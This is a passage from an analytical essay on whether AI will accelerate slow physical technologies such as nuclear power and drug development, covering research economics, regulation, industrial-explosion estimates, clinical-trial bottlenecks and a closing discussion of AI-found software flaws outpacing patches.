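This calculation is rough because OpenAI's staff includes people who do no research, and because a few years of very fast growth are not the steady state that the formula assumes. It also leaves out computing power. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown fivefold a year. Counting the computing power used for experiments as research effort would raise β further. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing computing power may have caused most algorithmic progress, because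 the most important new methods save more computing power at larger scale.

The value of β also matters for an intelligence explosion because its inverse, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. A β of 0.8 gives an r of about 1.3, close to the estimate of 1.2 that Davidson and colleagues cite, but a higher β could bring r below 1.

AI's inputs can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. Leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of the available chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI notes that once the laboratories have most of this supply, the growth of their computing power will depend on how fast the supply grows.

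### Are ideas really harder to find?

One objection is that Bloom and colleagues chose an odd standard, steady percentage gains from a constant number of researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings since the early 1970s made chips about 32 million times as dense, so it is hardly surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million took more researchers than going from one to two. Matt Clancy replies in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that researchers also have better computers and more knowledge to draw on, so standard growth models do predict steady percentage gains without more researchers.

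Another possibility is that researchers now pursue goals the figures leave out, such as crops that survive drought. Clancy calculates that the share of corn research aimed at yields would need to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent to explain the result, which seems too much. He also cites a study which found that research effort in machine learning grew about tenfold without speeding up progress.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They matched patents to census records covering all American firms with employees and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that spent 10 percent more on research typically gained 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more by the 2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken,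 but growth from other sources declined. Those sources could include changes in regulation or competition.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) report a compatible finding for American manufacturing in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. Returns to research rose, but rivals made its results obsolete sooner.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth. Their evidence weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy, but it casts much less doubt on the figures for chips and corn, which measure progress directly in transistors and bushels.

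### Does AI take money from slower fields?

AI companies and their suppliers now invest nearly $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. The other amounts in the table are rounded and date from about 2024 to 2026.

| Spending | Amount per year | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI data centres and equipment, worldwide | nearly $1 trillion | Investment |
| Energy supply, grids and efficiency, worldwide | $3.3 trillion | Investment |
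| Drug companies' research, worldwide | about $250 billion | Research |
| Governments' energy research, worldwide | about $50 billion | Research |
| US National Institutes of Health | about $48 billion | Mostly research |
| NASA | about $25 billion | Research and operations |

Most AI spending buys buildings and machines, so the fairest comparison is with the $3.3 trillion the world invests in energy each year. But AI spending is also large next to research budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, Anthropic would spend almost as much in a year as the National Institutes of Health, though much of its computing serves customers rather than research. Private fusion companies had raised about $10 billion in total by mid-2025, about what AI builders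 now spend in four days.

Some of this spending clearly makes work harder for other industries. Data centres compete with utilities for gas turbines, transformers and storage batteries, and buyers of all three have faced long waits or rising prices. AI companies also attract physicists and engineers with pay that few other employers can match, but nobody has measured how many would otherwise have worked on reactors or drugs.

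The evidence that AI has taken capital from medicine is weak. AI start-ups received about half of the world's venture capital in 2025, but investment in biotechnology peaked in 2021 and began to fall before the AI boom, as interest rates rose. The largest recent threat to public medical research in the United States was the White House's 2025 proposal to cut the National Institutes of Health's budget by about 40 percent, which Congress refused.

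AI companies are also putting money into energy. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor that its owner is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Google has contracts with companies developing enhanced geothermal plants, small reactors and fusion. AI companies can afford to be early customers because doubling the price of electricity would raise a data centre's total cost by only about 8 percent. Early orders matter because a new technology gets cheaper as companies gain experience building it.

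These contracts have not yet produced much electricity from new technologies, and restarting an old reactor doesn't improve its design. AI probably competes with energy projects for equipment in the short run and helps new energy technologies in the long run. AI can't have caused the slow progress in the first place, since American reactors were becoming more expensive in the 1970s, decades before anyone spent heavily on AI.

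### How much time rules add

The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. Their first new reactor entered service in July 2023, about fifteen years after the application, so licensing took about a quarter of the total time. That does not include any delays that safety rules caused during construction.

Other large American projects need an environmental impact statement, a detailed study of their effects, before a federal agency can approve them. Between 2010 and 2018, agencies took 4.5 years on average to complete one, and a quarter of the statements took more than six. Most federal decisions need only a much shorter review.

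Opponents can then sue. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined environmental cases that reached appeal courts between 2013 and 2022. The courts typically ruled about four years after the agency finished its review, and the agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. Many of these suits therefore delayed projects without changing them, but the agencies may have won so often because the threat of lawsuits made them careful.

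A local government can sometimes stop a project that federal regulators accept. A utility finished the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island in 1984 at a cost of about $6 billion. The county refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the state later arranged to close the plant, which never sold any power.

Drug trials take far longer than the regulator's review. Regulators require the trials, but doctors and insurers would want most of the evidence anyway. A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers without lowering the standard of proof, and typical review times fell from about two years to about one.

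Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this faster access had saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs the FDA later withdrew as unsafe. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, so hurrying the reviewers did cause some harm.

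### The same reactor in different countries

Comparing the same reactor design across countries helps separate the effects of its engineering from the effects of where it is built.

| Design | Site | Construction began | First power | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP1000 | Sanmen 1, China | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| AP1000 | Vogtle 3, United States | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| EPR | Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
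| EPR | Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| APR1400 | Shin Kori 3, South Korea | 2008 | 2016 | 7 |
| APR1400 | Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | 2012 | 2020 | 8 |

China's first AP1000 reactor, at Sanmen, took almost as long to build as the first in the United States, at Vogtle, although Chinese builders face few lawsuits or local vetoes. Problems with the coolant pumps caused much of the delay at Sanmen, so new engineering can hold up a project even where regulation doesn't. Costs differed far more than construction times. Published figures suggest that Sanmen cost less than a third as much per kilowatt as Vogtle, but Chinese wages are lower and outsiders can't audit the accounts.

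In 2019 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) certified that a version of South Korea's APR1400 reactor design meets American safety standards. South Korea builds the APR1400 for a fraction of Vogtle's cost, so the written standards are probably not the main reason American reactors are so expensive. The bigger factors may be how inspectors apply those standards on site, whether requirements change during construction, and how much practice the builders have.

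In 2016, Jessica Lovering and colleagues compared reactor costs in seven countries. They found that costs had fallen over several decades in South Korea and had risen more slowly in France than in the United States. South Korea and France each relied on one main utility that built a few designs repeatedly. Critics replied that nobody had independently checked the Korean figures.

Rules can also change the design. The French company EDF says that British regulators required 7,000 changes to the EPR at Hinkley Point, which increased the amount of steel by 35 percent and concrete by 25 percent. EDF has an interest in blaming regulators for the project's delays and expense, but if the figures are right, the rules made an already difficult reactor considerably harder to build.

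Shangwei Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that reactor construction costs in China roughly halved in the 2000s and then levelled off. Different rules and steady orders might make an American reactor several times cheaper, but no country's rules have yet made reactors cheaper year after year nearly as fast as solar power.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. At Vogtle, that limit would have cut about two and a half years from the fifteen. In March 2026 the NRC gave TerraPower a permit to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, two years after the company applied and ahead of the original schedule. TerraPower still needs a separate licence to operate the reactor.

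The commission has also changed how it hears objections. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most hearings should now take about a year, instead of the several years they often took. Hearings will begin while staff are still reviewing the design instead of afterwards, and the safety standards stay the same. Another new rule lets companies use test results from government demonstration reactors, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Both rules are only weeks old, too new to have brought any reactor into service sooner. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) describes a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that was still a proposal in July.

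For other projects, the Supreme Court ruled in May 2025 that judges should give agencies more freedom in deciding what an environmental review must cover. Congress is considering a larger change. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed, by 62 votes to 33, a permitting bill that would shorten environmental reviews and make them harder to challenge in court (Chastain, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Reform Bill, Sending It to the House*).

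Lavelle and Gearino (2026) explain in *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* that supporters of clean energy want the bill because it could speed up power line, wind and solar projects, but some environmentalists are sceptical. According to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, Indigenous groups object that it would weaken the government's duty to consult tribes about projects that affect them. The bill went to the House of Representatives and has had no effect yet.

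In 2025 the FDA began offering selected drugs a review within one to two months, which could save about a year of the ten or more that trials and review usually take. It also outlined a route to approval for treatments tailored to very rare mutations, like the gene-editing therapy for the baby in Philadelphia. In early 2026 its leaders said that one convincing main trial, instead of two, would normally be enough for approval. That should save more money than time, because companies often run the two trials in parallel. Many recent drugs had already won approval with one main trial.

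### What the rules prevent

People rarely credit regulation for the accidents it prevents. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but fewer than 20 known cases occurred in the United States, where the manufacturer had given out samples for testing. Trials also protect patients from drugs that don't work. About four in ten drugs that enter Phase 3 go no further, despite promising results in earlier tests.

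The containment building, one of the expensive parts of a reactor, kept nearly all the radioactive material inside when about half of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979. The reactor at Chernobyl had no comparable building when it exploded in 1986. In South Korea's cheaper programme, investigators found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. Several reactors shut down while workers replaced the parts.

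Safety rules can also protect companies from their less careful competitors. A company that takes risks to save money may cause its competitors to lose their licences. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors, including those not involved in the accident, and Germany sped up its plan to close its own.

Delay also causes harm, and its victims are harder to identify. A country that builds fewer reactors usually burns more coal and gas, and air pollution from these fuels kills people every year. A rule's benefits may not depend on a slow process. Regulators can save time by hiring more reviewers and holding hearings earlier, without lowering safety standards.

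### The votes against data centres

AI developers have recently met the kind of local resistance that nuclear plants and power lines have faced for decades. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters' reported concerns included electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026), as well as pollution (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

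These objections concern buildings and power supplies and don't stop a developer from improving its software. The places that held votes were probably more hostile than average, so the result doesn't mean that 98 percent of towns would refuse.

Local vetoes also block data centres less often than power lines, because a data centre's developer can go elsewhere. If a power line must cross 20 counties and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. A data centre needs only one willing town. If its developer asks 20 towns and each independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent.

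Statewide limits would remove much of this advantage. During her campaign, the incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, called for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may cost Texas as much as $3.3 billion.

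## Whether AI will speed up the slower technologies

When AI speeds up only some steps of a project, the others become the bottleneck. If it makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for discovery and six for trials, so discovery's share of the time, p, is 0.4. Making discovery ten times as fast would make the whole programme 1.56 times as fast, and even instant discovery would make it only 1.67 times as fast.

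This limit applies to how long each drug takes to reach patients, so AI could still increase the number of new drugs each year. If AI chose molecules so well that twice as many passed their trials, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though none would arrive sooner.

### What economic models predict

Thinking and experiments usually go on side by side, so economists use a different formula for research as a whole. Let x be the amount of thinking, which AI can multiply, and z the amount of everything else, such as laboratory work, machines and patients. If both start at 1, a simple version gives output as

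Y = (0.5/x + 0.5/z)^−1

As x grows without limit, 0.5/x approaches zero and Y approaches 2z. So even unlimited thinking can at most double output unless z grows too.

The limit disappears if thinking can easily replace the other inputs, for instance if a simulation can stand in for an experiment. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ:

Y = (0.5x^ρ + 0.5z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

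The simple version above has a σ of 0.5. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(xz), which Cotra uses for AI research. The table shows output when z stays at 1.

| σ | Twice the thinking | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | no limit |

The rows barely differ when the amount of thinking only doubles. Research effort has historically grown by a few percent a year, so past experience is a poor guide to what a hundredfold increase would do.

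Estimates of σ vary widely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for labour and capital, close to the top row. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for labour and computing power at AI companies. One version of its analysis finds 2.58, which would allow unlimited gains from extra labour alone. Another version, which uses much the same data but allows for the growing size of the leading experiments, finds about −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power.

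Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, model the economy as a chain of essential tasks whose scarcest "weak links" limit output. They estimate that 87 percent of American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after that year. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. Growth becomes explosive if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, but not until around 2060.

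These projections are fragile, partly because the pair identified which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even Jones's fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, puts automation too late. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by then.

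People can also move to the tasks that AI cannot do. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a toy model to show that even partial automation can bring a very large one-time gain. In a model of this kind with σ at 0.5, if AI does half of all tasks at almost no cost and all workers move to the other half, those tasks get twice as much labour and output rises fourfold. It would only have doubled if the workers had stayed put. Moving workers helps less in medicine. Chemists whom AI replaces could help run more trials, but a trial of a drug for lung scarring would still have to wait for the disease to progress.

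### A century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from more intelligence when other inputs are scarce. Similarly, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He still expects powerful AI, which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

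Amodei reasons that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. A shortage of skill seems to limit these discoveries, since the same people often make several. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, because many don't depend on one another and AI could work on them in parallel. He doubts that AI could make them a hundred times as often, because some discoveries have to come in order and experiments take time.

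CRISPR is a weaker example than it seems of a discovery that greater intelligence could have sped up. Researchers first noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Researchers spent much of the 25 years after 1987 finding out what the system did, and cleverer scientists would still have needed some of those experiments.

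Amodei blames slow clinical trials largely on drugs that barely work, since small effects take many patients to detect. He hopes better tests on cells and animals will reduce the number of failed trials. He thinks his forecast can still hold if each drug is delayed by about a year.

AI will probably help some fields more than others. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) turns Amodei's phrase into a model in which the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

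MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the forecast to technology as a whole. They argue that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. Their basic model is

yearly growth of technology ∝ S^0.75 / A^2.4

where S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent on S is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and dividing by a power of A makes each advance harder than the last. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. Over ten years this comes to 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 620 times the original effort. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which is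 about ten-million-fold in a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical work by treating research as 70 percent thinking and 30 percent laboratories, equipment and manual labour. To be safe, they raise the required effort to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their forecast. But their formula sets σ to 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments. With the same shares and a σ of 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise research effort at most 3.3-fold and the pace of progress about 2.5-fold. A century of progress would then take at least 40 years, unless the supply of experiments grew.

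They give reasons to expect better than this. Scientists could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought designing each remaining experiment. Companies would also have a strong incentive to build more laboratories. These are sensible arguments for a higher σ or a growing z, but they don't establish how large either would be. The pair concede in a footnote that if much of the remaining work must happen in sequence, "the case no longer seems clear".

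MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion of "asymmetric acceleration" matters more for the slower technologies. If some parts of life sped up tenfold, people would still think, learn and hold meetings at their usual speed, so the result would not be the same history happening faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century from 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

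MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the largest gains in fields that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. Their forecast of a century of progress in a decade is an average across fields, and they say the world could reach it even with no progress in medicine. AI could therefore speed up technology overall while leaving the slow fields further behind.

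### Robots that build robots

AI could also increase the supply of laboratories, machines and power plants. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how automated production might grow in three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and advising them as they work.
2. Robots replace the workers, and automated factories make the parts for more robots and more factories.
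3. Very small machines build things on the scale of atoms. Small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones, much as bacteria reproduce faster than elephants.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. AI might make the average worker twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning might triple output, based on the gap between the top firms and the average one. Office workers displaced by AI could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to 10.

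This estimate is probably too high. The best firms also have better machines, which AI advice cannot supply. Some of their advantage comes from having the best workers, so the calculation partly counts the same gain twice. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and space.

The first stage could still help with nuclear power, one of the slowest technologies. Workers at American nuclear sites lose 75 percent of their hours. If better planning cut that to 25 percent, they would get three times as much done without a new reactor design or robots.

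For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could double in number, starting from factories as a whole:

doubling time = value of physical capital / value it produces each year

American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Paying for labour and building factories quickly would lengthen this time. Running the factories day and night would shorten it, and good management by AI might shorten it by a further factor of two to four. With these adjustments, the estimate is a year or less.

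They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But robot makers would eventually have to build new factories, and the expense of building them very fast raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour then lowers it to about one year. The appendix concludes with a more cautious estimate of "a few years". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

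Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, based on experience curves in other industries. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and so on. Any number of doublings would then fit within six years, so physical limits would have to stop the process. They suggest that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations do.

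*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates a similar starting speed from more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself with the production methods of 2017. The calculation uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. An economy that can build its own workers could reinvest far more.

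The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how the estimate changes as Binder adds costs one by one. The figures below assume factories run around the clock except during maintenance.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free robots and computing | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing at realistic prices | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 70% | 1.0 years |
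| Delivery and construction take time | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

Binder's result and Davidson and Hadshar's are less independent than they look, because Binder helped bring the factory method to Davidson and Hadshar's attention, and both calculations compare what American industry makes with the capital it uses. Both also assume that AI can already do every factory job. Binder says current AI is not close to this, and that attempts to automate Binder's own job with it have failed.

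The change would also start slowly, because today's economy makes few of the right machines. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again.

How fast solar power can expand depends heavily on its design. If solar plants of today's design supplied all the electricity, power would be the slowest sector to expand, taking 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself and everything used to build it. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a system that robots could build quickly, with thin, light panels that need to last only one year instead of 25. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, it would return the energy used to make it in about 10 days. After allowing for factories and delays, the amount of solar power could double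 in about 16 days, compared with nearly five years for the world at the 2025 pace.

The calculation shows that such growth is physically possible, but not that anyone will achieve it. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks that chips and robots, with their long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does. When readers of the first part of the series raised the same concern about chips, Binder replied that chips make up only a small share of the capital required, but had not yet examined the industry in detail.

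Even if Binder is right, an industrial explosion without new science would mostly produce more of what already exists. It could make reactors and rockets cheap and plentiful, but would not by itself lead to a cure for dementia.

### Trials, politics and slow adoption

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, thinks Amodei confuses how often trials succeed with how long they take. Her *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) responds to an interview in which he suggested that better drugs could bring trials down to one year. Better drugs would succeed more often, but companies would still have to recruit patients, follow them and satisfy regulators.

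Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is Teslo's main example. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, so drug tests on them are a good guide to what will work. About 84 percent of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase 3 trials, compared with 58 percent of all drugs. Yet companies avoid the disease, and only two drugs for it are now in late-stage trials, because the trials are so expensive. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

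Amodei's point about large effects still has some force here. By a standard formula, the number of fractures a trial must record is roughly

fractures needed ≈ 31 / (ln h)²

where h is the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A drug that cuts fractures by 30 percent needs about 250 of them, and one that cuts them by 80 percent needs only 12. But patients can already get effective osteoporosis drugs, so a new one would have to beat those by the same margin, and checking for rare side effects would still take thousands of people. His forecast therefore needs AI to find drugs that work dramatically better than existing ones, which is a much stronger claim than that it will find drugs that work.

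A faster measure of success would help drugs with smaller effects too. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers attracted 112 percent more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA usually accepts early signs of benefit for blood cancers instead of waiting to see how long patients live, but does so only about half the time for solid tumours. AI could help to find these early signs, but regulators would still have to accept them. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a measure of success in osteoporosis trials, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than the science.

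*Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) extends the argument to politics. Builders have long known how to build good houses, but housing is more expensive than ever because people use planning rules to block construction. The team that treated the baby in Philadelphia with a personal gene-editing therapy has the science to treat other children but no affordable way to meet the manufacturing requirements.

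A large increase in AI-designed drugs could even lengthen the wait for regulatory review. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that the FDA might become a bottleneck as applications increase, and that companies will press it to accept weaker evidence.

On political obstacles, Binder argues that no government can hold back automation alone, because a neighbour that allows it will grow much faster. Teslo's account of China partly supports this. In about a decade, Chinese companies' share of large Western drug firms' licensing deals rose from zero to more than half, which Teslo attributes partly to faster trials. Competition can therefore weaken rules that slow development, but a decade is a long time compared with the pace of AI.

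Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most of the delay to come from adoption. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged whole factories around many small motors. The essay also reports that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

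That figure is now old, and Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Binder also thinks that adopting AI able to do any job would be more like hiring workers than installing a new kind of machine, because employers would not need to redesign their businesses around it. This is a reasonable reply if AI systems can learn a job as a new employee does. Until they can, the comparison with electricity seems closer.

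### How hard is each technology to build?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) argues that almost nobody estimates how hard particular technologies are to develop. Forecasters have studied how capable AI might become, but when they predict molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a few years, they mostly assume that enough capable AI workers could build them.

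Epoch AI suggests that researchers define one technology precisely, state what AI can do and which machines it controls, and then estimate the time and resources needed. Similar work has succeeded before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. It could find only one public attempt with explicit assumptions about AI, Binder's work on solar power.

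A rough estimate of this kind is possible for the last stage of a single drug's development. In Insilico's plan for its lung drug rentosertib, treatment takes 12 of the 48 months from the start of Phase 3 to approval. If AI could find every patient at once and the regulator decided on the day the results arrived, this stage would be four times as fast. Speeding it up further would require a quicker way to tell whether the drug works. Nobody seems to have published a similar estimate for a small reactor, a fusion plant or an Alzheimer's drug, although each would be more useful than another forecast of overall growth.

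### Evidence to watch for

The two sides expect different things over the next few years. The thresholds in this table are rough.

| Measure | Latest figure | Favours a large speed-up | Favours the sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 2 success of AI-discovered drugs | 4 of 10 by the end of 2023 | More than half of at least 50 drugs | Close to the usual 29% |
| Time from first human test to approval | About 10 years | Under 4 years, even for slow diseases | Little change, even for drugs that work well |
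| Time for the world's robots to double | 6 years | Under 2 years | Still 5 years or more |
| Working hours lost at Western reactor sites | Up to 75% | Under 25% where AI plans the work | No change |

Research budgets would also provide evidence about σ. If thinking starts at 50 percent of the budget and becomes ten times as plentiful, its share falls to 9 percent when σ is 0.5, because the money goes to scarce experiments, and rises to 76 percent when σ is 2. If drug companies spend a growing part of their budgets on trials as AI gets cheaper, that would suggest that thinking cannot easily replace trials. The test works only for tasks that AI already does, since AI's share of the budget would also rise if it took over new ones.

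Faster approvals alone would not settle the argument, because regulators are also changing their rules. Comparing countries would help, since drug companies in most of them can use similar AI models. If trials get shorter only where governments reform them, Teslo is right about the bottleneck, but if they get shorter everywhere, Amodei is probably right.

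## Whether dangers arrive before protections

If AI speeds up computer work long before it speeds up factories and clinical trials, some people may learn to cause new kinds of harm faster than others can build protection. The argument has three premises:

1. Some harms need mostly information, such as a program or a set of instructions.
2. Many protections need manufacturing, trials and installation.
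3. AI speeds up information work first.

The argument works even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally. Suppose AI makes each side's information work s times as fast and leaves its physical work unchanged. Then

time without protection = (defender's information work − attacker's information work)/s + (defender's physical work − attacker's physical work) − defender's head start

Protection comes first if the time defenders need minus the time attackers need is negative. Suppose an attacker needs 60 days to turn a known software flaw into an attack, while defenders need 10 days to write a repair and 30 to install it. If both start on the same day, defenders finish 20 days early. If AI makes information work 60 times as fast for both but installation still takes 30 days, the attack is ready after one day and computers stay exposed for about 29 days.

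As s grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the difference in physical work and the head start. The argument therefore fails wherever attackers have more physical work to do than defenders, or defenders begin early enough.

The third premise fits the evidence so far, since AI writes software in minutes while new drugs still need years of trials. The first premise holds only for some dangers. Physicists have understood the principles of nuclear weapons for about 80 years, yet only nine countries have them, largely because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. Software attacks require almost nothing but information. Causing a pandemic takes more physical resources than a software attack but fewer than a nuclear weapon.

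### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software is the simplest test because attack and repair are both digital. In early 2026, one of Anthropic's models found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025 (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*).

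In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and software projects access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they can find flaws before attackers do. Epoch AI reports that 21 major organisations, including Microsoft and Google, disclosed over 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June as in any month before the model's announcement. More people were also looking for flaws, which may explain part of the increase.

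Repairs have not kept up. Much of the world's software relies on open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers often maintain this code. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
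| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a patch doubled. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day over this period, and at that pace the backlog would take nearly four years to clear even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

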